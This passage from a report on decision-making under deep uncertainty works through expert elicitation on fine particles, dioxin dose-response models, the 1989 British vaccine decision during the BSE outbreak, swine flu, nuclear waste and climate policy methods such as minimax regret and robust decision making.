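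The experts also mostly agreed about cause and effect. Ten of the 12 put the probability of a causal link at 90 per cent or more. Eleven saw no good evidence for a threshold below which particles are harmless to the whole population. All 12 used the same basic type of curve, in one piece or two, so their slopes measured nearly the same thing. If half the panel had believed in a different mechanism, a median of 1 per cent from one expert and 0.5 per cent from another might have been estimates of parameters in two different models.

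In the pilot, the consultants asked about the relative toxicity of different kinds of particle, such as those from diesel exhaust. Experts there and at a later symposium thought there was too little research for meaningful judgments. The consultants therefore dropped the question, although it still mattered to the EPA, and the full study treated all PM2.5 alike. Specialists could presumably have supplied percentiles if pressed, but little evidence would have supported those figures.

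Morgan makes a similar distinction in climate research. The amount the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles is a number inside a model, and he and his colleagues have asked experts for probability distributions for it. The rule China will use to choose its climate policy late in this century is a question about the model itself, and he thinks this kind of uncertainty is often more important. When analysts lack the time or agreed information to elicit expert judgments, the Institute of Medicine suggests standard default assumptions, with written criteria for departing from them.

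Because the 12 experts relied on the same few studies, their answers were not independent, and a flaw common to those studies could make the whole panel wrong in the same direction. Expert K, for example, thought that smoking might still explain part of the apparent effect, since some studies relied on questionnaires to find out who smoked. Averaging his answer with the other 11 does not show whether he was right.

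### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

Experts are well calibrated if their ranges contain the truth as often as they say they will, such as nine times in ten for 90 per cent ranges. They can achieve this with very wide ranges, so to be useful they also have to keep them fairly narrow. Morgan says a large literature shows that both experts and lay people are systematically overconfident. EPA reports some better results, including a study in which exposure specialists predicted benzene concentrations fairly well. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, also do well.

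The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by their performance on a test. Besides the question of interest, the experts answer *calibration questions* from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each question they give, say, a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45 per cent between the 5th and 50th, 45 per cent between the 50th and 95th, and 5 per cent above the 95th.

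With 20 questions, the ideal pattern is therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart at least as far from this pattern by chance. An expert who matches it exactly scores 1. One with a pattern of 3, 7, 7 and 3, whose ranges miss the truth six times instead of twice, scores about 0.10. With 5, 5, 5 and 5, the score drops to about 0.00014. Cooke multiplies this by a second score for how concentrated the expert's distributions are, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. The second score usually varies much less, so narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration.

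Cooke's method will almost inevitably look good if analysts test the weights on the same questions they used to set them, a criticism Robert Clemen made in 2008. When he tested it on questions held back from the weighting, it did not clearly beat a simple average. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, ran a larger test on 33 studies. They set the weights with 80 per cent of the calibration questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The performance-weighted answers were somewhat less well calibrated than the simple average but much more informative, so the advantage depends partly on how much one values a narrow range.

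This is decent evidence for performance weighting, but it comes from the calibration questions. The analyst usually has to assume that experts who do well on those will also do well on the question of interest, because the true answer to that question seldom becomes known.

The consultants decided against using calibration questions in the particle study because they doubted they could write ones equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists. The study therefore provides no measured reason to trust either Expert E or Expert K over the other. Calibration questions might have shown which of them gives ranges that are too narrow. They would probably have been less useful for comparing the experts' judgments of the causal link, where the two differed most, because estimating a concentration is a different skill from judging whether a statistical association is causal.

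### What it is worth to find out

Elicitation describes what experts believe now. Value-of-information analysis can help officials decide whether to pay for more research before they act. The Institute of Medicine explains it with a business example. A company division can choose between a safe option that brings $500,000 and a risky one that brings $1 million if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise. The event has a probability of 0.4, so the risky option is worth $400,000 on average and the manager should take the safe one.

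Suppose she could find out in advance whether the event will happen. She would learn that it will four times in ten and take the $1 million, and she would take the safe $500,000 the other six times. Her expected profit would be $700,000, which is $200,000 more than she can expect without the information, so she should pay at most $200,000 for it.

The value of the information depends heavily on the probability of the event. Up to a probability of 0.5, she would choose the safe option without the information. Having it gains her $500,000 if the event happens, so its value is $500,000 times the probability. That is $5,000 at 0.01 and peaks at $250,000 at 0.5, where the two options are equally good. Above 0.5, she would take the risk without the information, so it helps only if the event doesn't happen, and at 0.9 its value is back down to $50,000.

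Research is seldom perfect. If the event has a probability of 0.4, a forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the event happens, is worth $100,000, half as much as certainty. A forecast that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because a favourable result would raise the probability only to 0.5, not enough to make the risky option better than the safe one. Settling the disagreement between Experts E and K would likewise be worth nothing for a decision about the $10 billion rule, because both experts' figures support that rule, but it could be worth a great deal for the $50 billion rule.

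Waiting also has drawbacks. The Institute of Medicine lists the cost of the research, the harm from delaying action, and the cost of changing a decision after it has taken effect. If the true effect of particles is 1 per cent, each year's delay in lowering the national average by 1 microgram leads to about 24,000 deaths. A regulator also has to defend the calculation in public, and the Institute admits that many of the assumptions in it are subjective and hard to defend.

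All of these calculations start from a probability, which makes them hard to use under deep uncertainty, though a rough probability is sometimes enough. In the business example, perfect information that costs $100,000 is worth buying at any probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so two partners who say 0.3 and 0.7 can agree to buy it. If one says 0.01 and the other 0.5, the information is worth $5,000 to the first and $250,000 to the second, so they still have to argue about the probability.

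## Dioxin and the choice between models

The 12 experts on fine particles all used the same basic type of curve and differed over its slope, but specialists on dioxin disagreed about which type to use. Dioxins are toxic compounds released by combustion and chemical manufacturing, and people take them in mostly through meat, dairy products and fish. Nearly all the evidence on whether they cause cancer comes from laboratory animals and from workers with far more dioxin in their bodies than other people. A regulator setting a limit for everyone else has to estimate a risk too small to observe.

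Analysts call this *low-dose extrapolation* and do it in two steps. First they fit a curve to the data and choose a *point of departure*, a dose near the bottom of the observed range that has a small but measurable effect. For dioxin, the EPA used the dose that causes one extra cancer death per 100 people. Analysts then extend the estimate from that dose down to zero. If they use a straight line, a thousandth of the dose carries a thousandth of the risk, or one extra death per 100,000 people.

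### Two curves through the same data

The largest study the EPA used, which Steenland and colleagues published in 2001, covered 3,538 workers, 256 of whom had died of cancer. The researchers had blood measurements for only 170 men. They estimated the other workers' exposure from their jobs, and estimated past blood levels from current ones using the rate at which the body clears dioxin.

They fitted two curves. In the power model, the cancer death rate is proportional to the dose raised to the power 0.097, so every doubling of the dose raises the rate by about 7 per cent. Doubling a tiny dose takes very little dioxin, so the risk climbs steeply at first and then flattens. In the piecewise linear model, a 7 per cent rise takes about 15 nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight, whatever the starting level, until the slope changes at a much higher dose.

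The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Dioxin and Related Compounds* (2006), a review of the EPA's 2003 draft assessment, compares estimates of the dose that raises cancer risk by 1 per cent. The estimate is 1.38 nanograms per kilogram under the power model and 18.6 under the linear model, about 13 times as high. These doses are average amounts in the body over a lifetime, not daily intakes.

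The power model therefore implies the stricter standard. To keep the extra risk to 1 in 100,000, a straight line down from each point of departure would allow 0.0186 nanograms per kilogram under the linear model but only 0.00138 under the power model. The Institute of Medicine gives the same two doses in its 2013 appendix but says that the linear model could lead to the more stringent standard. This is backwards, because under the linear model it takes more dioxin to do the same harm, which makes dioxin less potent. The EPA had set the power model aside because it predicted "unreasonably high" risks at the levels already found in the general population. The mistake may come from confusing the two steps, because below the point of departure a straight line does usually give higher risks than the alternatives.

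The EPA also used two smaller studies, by Becher and colleagues (1998) and by Ott and Zober (1996). The table shows the dose that gives men a 1 per cent increase in risk under each curve.

| Study | Cancer deaths | Curve | Dose (ng/kg) | 95% range (ng/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steenland and colleagues | 256 | Power | 1.38 | 0.71 to 8.95 |
| Steenland and colleagues | 256 | Piecewise linear | 18.6 | 11.5 to 49 |
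| Becher and colleagues | 124 | Power | 6 | 3 to 150 |
| Becher and colleagues | 124 | Additive | 18.2 | 9.5 to 200 |
| Becher and colleagues | 124 | Multiplicative | 32.2 | 16 to 1,000 |
| Ott and Zober | 13 | Multiplicative | 50.9 | 25 to infinity |

With 13 deaths, the range has no upper end, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 124 deaths, the three curves give different central estimates, but their ranges overlap so much that parameter uncertainty matters more than the choice of curve. With 256 deaths, the ranges are narrower and no longer overlap. The studies also differ in other ways, but one would expect this pattern as data accumulate, because they narrow each model's range without showing which model is right. An analyst who picked one of Steenland's curves and reported its 95 per cent range would leave out every value in the other curve's range.

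Even these ranges omit some parameter uncertainty. The EPA assumed that the body takes 7.1 years to clear half its dioxin. The agency calculated that a figure of four years would make its estimate of the workers' past exposure roughly four times as high, which would also raise the doses in the table.

### Fit and biological plausibility

When nobody knows how a chemical causes cancer, expert committees have recommended choosing a model that fits the data and makes biological sense. The National Research Council chose its arsenic model in 2001 on those grounds. For dioxin, the workers' data are thinnest near the point of departure, where the choice of model matters most and the cancer death rate is about 9 per cent above normal. Of Steenland's six exposed groups, one had a rate 2 per cent above the comparison group's, and the other five had rates at least 26 per cent above it. The power model's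 slope was statistically significant, but the National Research Council warned that a significant slope does not show that a curve fits well.

A bigger study would not help much. Suppose 11 per cent of men die of cancer by the age of 75. Researchers would need about 15,000 exposed men and 15,000 unexposed men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an extra risk of 1 in 100 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 155 million in each group. Animal experiments have the same limitation. Researchers gave another carcinogen to more than 24,000 mice to find the shape of the dose-response curve. Liver tumours seemed to follow a straight line, but bladder tumours were much rarer at low doses than a straight line would predict.

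The review committee therefore relied heavily on biology. Dioxin binds to a receptor in the cell rather than damaging DNA directly, and several more steps have to follow before a tumour grows. The body can probably counteract small disturbances at each step, so the risk should fall faster than the dose, perhaps to zero. If the risk falls with the square of the dose, a dose one hundredth of the point of departure carries an extra risk of 1 in a million, compared with 1 in 10,000 if it falls in proportion to the dose.

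The committee agreed unanimously that the evidence justified using a curve of this kind below the point of departure. It noted that the EPA had accepted thresholds for pesticides that cause thyroid tumours by disturbing hormones. But the committee could not exclude a straight line. The latest rat experiments pointed towards a curve, though their margins of error did not rule out a roughly linear response. People also already carry some dioxin and similar chemicals in their bodies, so an additional dose might fall on a part of the curve where risk rises steadily.

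The biological argument also counts against the power model, which rises fastest at low doses. But the committee objected to how the EPA had dropped it. The agency had not explained what risk would have been reasonable, and the committee wanted it to either give a scientific reason for dropping the model or treat it the same as the other curves. This seems fair, since analysts who discard a model because its answer looks too high are partly reporting what they already believed.

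### Weights and averages

Analysts can weight several models instead of choosing one. Sometimes they ask experts for the weights, as Ye and colleagues did in 2008 for five models of groundwater flow around Death Valley. The Institute of Medicine knew of only a handful of environmental examples. The dioxin review similarly suggested that the EPA could have put probabilities on the rival options for each assumption and calculated a distribution for the risk.

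*Bayesian model averaging* is a formal way to combine such weights with data. Let Δ be the quantity of interest, such as the risk at a given dose, D the data, and M₁ to Mₖ the models. Then

P(Δ | D) = P(Δ | M₁, D) × P(M₁ | D) + … + P(Δ | Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ | D)

Each model contributes its own distribution for Δ, multiplied by the model's probability given the data. That probability comes from Bayes' rule:

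P(Mᵢ | D) = P(D | Mᵢ) × P(Mᵢ) / [P(D | M₁) × P(M₁) + … + P(D | Mₖ) × P(Mₖ)]

Here P(Mᵢ) is the model's weight before seeing the data, and P(D | Mᵢ) is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters. If the workers' data were four times as probable under the linear model as under the power model, equal starting weights would become 0.8 for the linear model and 0.2 for the power model.

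The mean of 1.38 and 18.6 is about 10 nanograms per kilogram, which is above the whole 95 per cent range for the power model and below the whole range for the linear one. An analyst who weighted the models equally and treated both ranges as probabilities would give only about a 2.5 per cent chance that the true dose lies between 8.95 and 11.5. A limit based on 10 would allow about seven times the intended risk if the power model is right, and would be nearly twice as strict as intended if the linear model is right. Reporting only the mean hides this disagreement, which the full distribution would show as a separate peak for each model.

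The result also depends on what the analyst averages. She could average the two models' risks at a given low dose instead of their points of departure, using a straight line from each point of departure down to zero. That average is equivalent to a point of departure of about 2.6, because the power model's much higher risk dominates it. It is better for estimating how many cancers to expect, but an official can still learn little from it about how far the models disagree.

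The result also depends on which models are listed. Becher's additive and multiplicative curves are both nearly straight at low doses, so equal weights on his three curves would give two-thirds of the total to roughly straight lines. More seriously, making the weights add up to 1 assumes that one of the listed models is true. Suppose there is a threshold below which dioxin causes no cancer, but the analyst has listed only the power and linear models. New data will then shift weight towards whichever of the two is less wrong. If the results of each of three new studies are three times as probable under the linear model as under the power model, equal starting weights become 27 to 1, and the analyst will be 96 per cent confident in a false model.

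She could set aside some probability for "none of these", but that option has no curve and so no risk to include in the average. The same problem arises with the chance that a whole argument about AI risk is flawed.

### Defaults and the burden of proof

Agencies often avoid weighting models by using a default until the evidence is good enough to replace it. The EPA's default below the point of departure was a straight line. Its 2005 cancer guidelines called for a nonlinear approach when assessors had enough data to establish how the chemical acts and to conclude that the response is not linear at low doses. The chemical also had to show no activity, such as causing mutations, that would suggest a straight line.

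Defaults cause trouble when people disagree about how much evidence is enough to replace them. The EPA and the review committee both accepted that dioxin acts through a receptor, but the EPA thought the data inadequate to rule out a straight line, while the committee thought them adequate to favour a curve. Both could be right. The committee wanted the EPA to show results for both models. If the agency still preferred a straight line, it could present that as a decision about how cautious to be rather than as a scientific finding. In 2009 the National Academies asked the EPA for written criteria for replacing each default. Such criteria could have shortened the argument over dioxin, though somebody would still have had to decide how demanding to make them.

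### The unfinished assessment

The EPA completed its first dioxin assessment in 1985. It announced a new one in April 1991, according to the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Dioxin Reassessment* (2001). A University of Washington timeline (2007) lists drafts in 1994, 2000 and 2003, with reviewers raising questions about the models. After the 2006 review, the EPA expected to finish by the end of 2010. It then split the work, publishing a volume on effects other than cancer in February 2012 and promising the cancer volume "as expeditiously as possible". In October 2025, the EPA's *Supporting Documents for 2,3,7,8-Tetrachlorodibenzo-p-dioxin (TCDD)* still listed only the first volume.

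The Institute of Medicine attributes long delays to disagreement over the model for low doses. The campaign group EWG blames pressure from the chemical and defence industries. Both explanations could be true, because an unresolved scientific question gives a company grounds to ask for another review. But the EPA finished the non-cancer volume, which also mattered to industry. This suggests that the dispute over the cancer curve contributed to the delays independently of industry pressure.

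The cancer volume now looks unlikely to appear in its planned form. In April 2026 the EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, moved this kind of work from the agency's central chemical assessment programme to the offices that write the rules. The agency had already reassigned most of the programme's scientists, according to Salon's *A huge setback* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation. Fotouhi (2026), in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, does not mention dioxin, but he lists the shape of the dose–response curve among the "science policy judgments" that each office should make for itself. This means two offices could choose different curves for the same chemical.

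In the meantime, officials have needed a figure for dioxin's cancer risk per unit of daily dose. Iowa DNR's *Chemical Specifics*, part of a state risk calculator, lists one that is less than a fifth of the figure in the EPA's 2003 draft. The EPA says nobody should use that draft for regulation.

Two models can differ 13-fold without the uncertainty being deep, because both may support the same rule or everyone may accept the same weights for them. Dioxin came closer to deep uncertainty because no feasible study could observe the risk at everyday doses, and the parties disagreed about how much indirect evidence it should take to displace the default. Another rat experiment could strengthen the case for a curve without settling how strong that case has to be. Model averaging would probably not have settled the dispute either, because people who disagree about how much evidence is needed are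 likely to disagree about the weights too. By 2010, when the EPA had hoped to finish, research had not produced an agreed model and seemed unlikely to do so soon.

Regulators made more progress where they did not need the cancer curve. The European Food Safety Authority based its opinion *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* (2018) on damage to semen quality. In June 2026, after the World Health Organization had revised its factors for comparing the toxicity of different dioxins, the authority cut its tolerable intake by about two-thirds, to 0.6 picograms per kilogram of body weight a week, according to Agence Europe's *EFSA’s new health-based guidance value reduces tolerable exposure to dioxins in EU*. In the United States, efforts to reduce dioxin had already lowered the amounts in the environment and in people's blood by 2006. Because exposure was falling,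 waiting for a cancer assessment was less dangerous than it would have been with a growing hazard.

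## Childhood vaccines during the BSE outbreak and a decision that could not wait

In the late 1980s, British health officials realised that childhood vaccines might carry bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. Manufacturers grew the microbes for some vaccines in serum from the blood of unborn calves. Officials had to decide whether to stop immunising children against diseases such as diphtheria and whooping cough, and they could not leave the question open for decades, as American regulators could with dioxin while exposure fell.

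The Institute of Medicine uses the decision about childhood vaccines during the BSE outbreak as its example of a decision under deep uncertainty. Its account comes from a 2011 speech by Michael Rawlins, who advised the government at the time of the decision. He later became founding chairman of NICE, Britain's body for evaluating medical treatments, according to the Prince Mahidol Award's *Sir Michael David Rawlins*.

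### What the officials did not know

Rawlins listed four gaps in the science. The table classifies each one and gives his estimate of how long research would have taken.

| Unknown | Kind of uncertainty | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether BSE had the same cause as scrapie, a similar disease of sheep | Model | Two or three years |
| Whether cows passed BSE to their unborn calves | Model (whether this happens at all) and parameter (how often) | Not stated |
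| Whether vaccines made with the serum contained infected material | Parameter, for a quantity that probably varied between batches | Two or three years |
| How the chance of disease depended on the dose | Model (the shape of the curve) and parameter (its slope) | Two years |

The link with scrapie mattered because people had eaten meat from infected sheep for many years without apparent harm. That history was reassuring if BSE was scrapie in a new host, but much less so if it was a new strain. The Human and Veterinary Medicines Briefing Group's *Minutes of Meeting Held on 22.2.89* (1989), which list Rawlins among the invited experts, mention a mutant strain as a possibility.

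Officials knew something about variability. About one adult cow in 1,000 had developed BSE in the past year, and some parts of the country had more cases than others. If one in 1,000 mothers was infected, a batch of serum pooled from 1,000 calves would have had a 63 per cent chance of including at least one calf from an infected mother. But this figure was of little use unless officials also knew whether infected cows passed BSE to their calves.

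The health department also had no list of the medicines made with bovine ingredients. This fifth gap was not deep, because the department could ask the companies. It planned to send them a questionnaire and request answers by 1 May, less than ten weeks away. The scientific questions would take years of research, but the group had to agree its advice that day. The deadline was partly political. The group said that the usual advice when so little was known would have been only to monitor the situation. It rejected this because it expected a government-commissioned report on BSE, by a committee under Richard Southwood, to come out two days later.

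### The break-even probability

Rawlins said that if the country abandoned immunisation for three years, the risk of lethal infectious diseases "approached 100 percent". This is more plausible for whooping cough than for diphtheria, which had become very rare in Britain. In the 1970s, a scare over the whooping cough vaccine led many parents to refuse it, and large epidemics followed.

The risk of continuing was unknown, but officials did not need an exact figure to compare the options. Let q be the probability that the old diseases return if vaccination stops, and p the probability that continuing causes a BSE epidemic in infants. Suppose that epidemic would be K times as bad as the return of the old diseases. If the return counts as a loss of 1, stopping has an expected loss of q and continuing has an expected loss of p × K. Continuing is therefore better when

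p < q / K

If q is close to 1 and a BSE epidemic would be 10 times as bad as the return of the old diseases, continuing to vaccinate is better as long as p is below 10 per cent. If the epidemic would be 100 times as bad, the limit is 1 per cent. Lowering q to 0.8 changes these limits only to 8 and 0.8 per cent, so it hardly matters whether Rawlins was exactly right about the old diseases. The probability p covers only the extra risk from vaccines, since children who ate beef might be exposed to BSE anyway.

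This is the simplest form of *break-even reasoning*, in which we need to know only whether a probability is above or below the point where the best choice changes. Two advisers who put p at 0.01 per cent and 5 per cent disagree by a factor of 500, but if K is 10, both should recommend continuing to vaccinate. If K is 100, the second should recommend stopping.

An adviser might find an upper limit for p without estimating it directly. Suppose an epidemic required four things to be true: BSE can infect people, cows pass it to their unborn calves, it survives into the vaccine, and a dose contains enough of it to cause disease. If she thinks each of these is no more likely than not, assuming the earlier ones are true, p is at most 0.5 to the power 4, or about 6 per cent. That is low enough to justify continuing when K is 10. When K is 100, she would have to argue that each is at most about 31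 per cent likely, which is hard to support with so little evidence.

Her limit also depends on all four steps being necessary, but serum might have picked up infected tissue in the slaughterhouse even if cows never infected their calves. With only three steps, the limit is 12.5 per cent, which is too high even when K is 10.

K could also have been far more than 100, because so many children were at risk. According to a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (2000), 2.11 million children aged two or under received a primary course of diphtheria vaccine between 1989 and 1991–92. Suppose, for illustration, that stopping these vaccinations would have led to 500 deaths. Continuing them would then have saved lives on balance only if the average child's risk of fatal disease from BSE in the vaccine was below about 1 in 4,200. An official could not show that the risk was below that threshold just by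 calling it small, and the problem is worse for AI catastrophe, where the possible loss is much larger.

### Vaccinating with safer ingredients

Officials could stop vaccinating, carry on as before, or carry on and change where the serum came from. Rawlins describes only the first two options. The Human and Veterinary Medicines Briefing Group discussed guidelines under which bovine material would ideally come from calves less than six months old that had never eaten feed made from cattle or sheep. It also considered sourcing it from certified herds and countries without BSE.

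The group was more worried about injected and implanted products than about anything people swallowed, and thought even the risk from injections "slight" and "theoretical". It worried that strict rules could cause epidemics if companies could not supply enough vaccine or the public turned against vaccination. It therefore treated the guidelines as an ideal that officials could change with experience, and proposed a working group to follow the problem.

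This compromise did not settle what to do with vaccine that companies had already made. According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE risk from vaccinations*, the health minister Yvette Cooper told the Commons that doctors and nurses went on using this vaccine until it expired in 1993. She said officials had feared epidemics if they withdrew it. Norman Baker, an opposition MP, called the failure to withdraw it "appalling".

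Baker's complaint is harder to answer than the case for abandoning vaccination. Withdrawing old stock might have caused a shortage, but this was less certain than the effect of three years without vaccine. If the chance of a shortage bad enough to bring the diseases back was 20 per cent, q falls to 0.2. Using up the old stock is then better only if p is below 2 per cent when K is 10, or below 0.2 per cent when K is 100. The right choice depended largely on how quickly manufacturers could replace the old vaccine. Officials could find that out much sooner than they could learn about prions, the misfolded proteins thought to cause BSE.

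There were reasons to think p was low. The health minister Lord Hunt told the House of Lords that serum was a nutrient for growing microbes, not an ingredient of the finished vaccines (Hansard, 2000). Manufacturers purified the product afterwards to remove such material. But in 1989 nobody had evidence on whether infected material got through, so nobody knew how much purification reduced the risk.

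The group also left oral products out of the guidelines, partly because rules for them would have raised awkward questions about food and gelatin capsules. In October 2000 Britain recalled an oral polio vaccine after learning that its maker had used British fetal calf serum from a period when BSE was a risk. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Vaccines and Variant CJD (vCJD) Questions and Answers*, using that serum broke European guidelines.

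### A good outcome and the reasons for it

The Institute of Medicine says that luckily no outbreak of BSE-related disease followed, which is true only of disease from vaccines. In 1996 the British government acknowledged that BSE had probably spread to people, in whom it causes variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD). Farmers Weekly reported 52 deaths from vCJD in its article on the vaccine dispute. The FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Vaccines Manufactured with Bovine-Derived Materials* found no evidence that a vaccine had caused any case.

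Rawlins thought that officials had reached the right conclusion, though perhaps not for the right reasons. The 1989 minutes repeat the Southwood committee's opinion that cattle would prove to be "dead-end" hosts and that BSE was unlikely to affect human health. Vaccination was the right choice, but this was a poor reason for it because BSE could infect people. The break-even argument was a better reason because it allowed for that possibility.

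The outcome is also weak evidence that the risk was small. If continuing had carried a 20 per cent chance of an epidemic, above both the 10 per cent and the 1 per cent limits, there would still have been no epidemic four times in five. At a 0.1 per cent chance, there would have been none 999 times in 1,000. The absence of an epidemic therefore favours the lower figure by only about 1.25 to 1.

By 2000 analysts had better research and a model they could put numbers into, so the FDA was able to attempt numerical estimates. The FDA's *Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE)* uses British fetal calf serum as one of its examples. The same page cites an official estimate that eating a beef meal in Europe carried a vCJD risk of less than about 1 in 10 billion. The FDA's advisers said in July 2000 that the risk from fetal calf serum was very low but possible, and that manufacturers using serum from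 countries with a BSE risk should switch immediately. The agency still recommended using the existing vaccines, which was much the same policy as Britain's in 1989.

### Swine flu and the missing review points

The American swine flu programme of 1976 also began with a possible epidemic and little time to decide. In February a new strain of influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and infected perhaps 200 others. Some specialists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country.

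Manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine, so it made sense to order it early even if an epidemic was unlikely. But the government treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, and vaccination began in October even though no further outbreak had appeared over the summer. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme because some had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in all.

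Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at the start and for not preparing to reconsider. The break-even calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose an epidemic would harm one unvaccinated person in 1,000 about as badly as Guillain–Barré syndrome would, and the vaccine would prevent all of that harm. Vaccination would then be worth the risk of the syndrome only if the probability of an epidemic were above 1 per cent. Someone who put that probability at 10 per cent in March and 0.1 per cent in October should have ordered the vaccine but kept it in storage.

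Officials could not have done this calculation in October, because they did not yet know about the side effect. They could have decided in March to start vaccinating only if the strain appeared somewhere else, which would have protected people from unforeseen side effects. But influenza can spread faster than clinics can vaccinate, so in a real epidemic this rule might have led to more deaths. A planned review before October would still have made officials weigh these risks again with the summer's evidence. The British group had at least arranged to collect more information and left its guidelines open to change.

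### Nuclear waste and a horizon of 100,000 years

Review points are useful when evidence will arrive while people can still act on it. This is seldom true of an underground repository for nuclear waste, which has a time horizon of 100,000 years. Physicists can predict radioactive decay very well. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so roughly 6 per cent of it will remain after 100,000 years. They are much less sure how groundwater will flow after the climate changes, how long the containers will last, or whether people will drill into the site after forgetting what is there.

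The uncertainty about vaccines was deep because officials needed an answer before the experiments could finish. Three more years would have removed much of that uncertainty, but no realistic delay would do the same for nuclear waste. Engineers who test a container for 50 years still have to extrapolate to 100,000 years. A government could keep the repository open for a century and remove the waste if it leaked, but that would cover only a thousandth of the period.

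Break-even reasoning is also less helpful for nuclear waste. In 1989 officials could treat the harm from stopping vaccination as nearly certain and compare the other risks with it. The alternative to burying waste is keeping it at the surface, where its safety depends on people guarding and repackaging it for as long as it stays dangerous. Nobody can say how likely people are to keep doing that, so even a low upper limit on the chance of an underground leak does not show which option is safer.

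## Climate policy and choosing without agreed probabilities

Climate policy, like nuclear waste, involves harm over centuries, and no option has known consequences. But governments can revise climate policy every few years as evidence arrives. Deciding what to do first is harder. Break-even reasoning helped with childhood vaccines because officials had one main unknown probability to compare with a threshold. Climate policy depends on many unknowns at once, and plausible probabilities often fall on both sides of the point where the best policy changes.

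### Why the probabilities are in dispute

*Climate sensitivity* is how much the Earth's surface eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. It is one of the most studied numbers in climate science. *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner, 2014) compares 20 probability distributions for it. Most put much of their probability between 2 and 4.5°C, and together they suggest that a value below 1°C is very unlikely. They disagree most about the high values, where warming would do the most damage.

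Averaging the 20 would not settle the matter, because the climate models behind them share many features and draw on related data, and nobody can measure how much they depend on one another. Scientists also cannot find out which model is best, because they would need an exact copy of the Earth to expose to more carbon dioxide.

Economic forecasts are even less reliable. Between 2002 and 2012, hydraulic fracturing helped lower the US price of natural gas from $12 to less than $4 per million British thermal units, and gas replaced some coal. Few people would have predicted this a decade earlier. Heal and Millner also describe a reanalysis of seven studies of the economic effects of climate change, most of which had relied on a single climate model. Using the full range of models made the margins of error up to five times as wide. People also disagree about how much weight to give future generations,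 which is a question of values. Climate policy therefore meets all three conditions for deep uncertainty in RAND's 2003 definition, and Heal and Millner did not expect research to do much to change this within a few decades.

The philosopher John Broome recommends making a best guess at the probabilities anyway and choosing the policy with the highest expected value. The main worry, which the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) describe in *Tough enough?*, is that the best policy under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence does not rule out.

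### Regret in a small example

Suppose a government is choosing between three policies. The table gives the total loss, in billions of dollars, from each policy in three possible futures. The loss includes the cost of the policy and the damage from climate change.

| Policy | Mild future | Middle future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: do little | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| B: moderate cuts in emissions | 20 | 35 | 80 |
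| C: rapid cuts in emissions | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Three advisers accept these figures but disagree about the probabilities, so each expects a different policy to lose least.

| Probability of mild, middle and severe futures | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Expected loss from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 7.2 | 22.4 | 60 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 52 | 36.5 | 60 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 148 | 65 | 60 |

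The government could instead look at *regret*, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. In the severe future, C is best, with a loss of 60, so A has a regret of 140 and B a regret of 20. Across all three futures, the largest regret is 140 for A, 20 for B and 60 for C. Under the *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in the early 1950s, the government would choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is B.

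An older rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. That would be C, which never loses more than 60. Heal and Millner call minimax regret less conservative than maximin because it is based on missed opportunities instead of worst cases. A third approach, *satisficing*, is to set a standard and look for options that meet it. If the government can tolerate a loss of up to 80, B and C both meet the standard in every future.

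### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, extends this kind of comparison to hundreds or thousands of futures. Analysts usually agree on a forecast and then look for the best plan for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, say that this can lead to deadlock if people argue about the forecast, or to overconfidence if they trust it. Robust decision making instead starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails.

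One of their examples is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but left out climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency re-examine the plan.

They began by listing the options, which were the 2005 plan and several possible improvements. The unknowns included the future climate, the price of imported water and whether the agency would meet its recycling goals. A computer model of the water system calculated what each plan would cost, including the cost of any shortages. The agency decided that a plan failed if this total was at least 20 per cent above its original best estimate.

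Next, the analysts ran the 2005 plan through 200 futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. It failed in about 120 of them.

They then looked for what the failures had in common, a step called *scenario discovery*. One common technique starts with the full range of every unknown. The computer repeatedly trims a thin slice off one end of one range, choosing whichever slice leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining cases. The result is a short description of the conditions under which the plan tends to fail. Trimming further makes the description more accurate but leaves out more of the failures, so the analyst has to balance the two.

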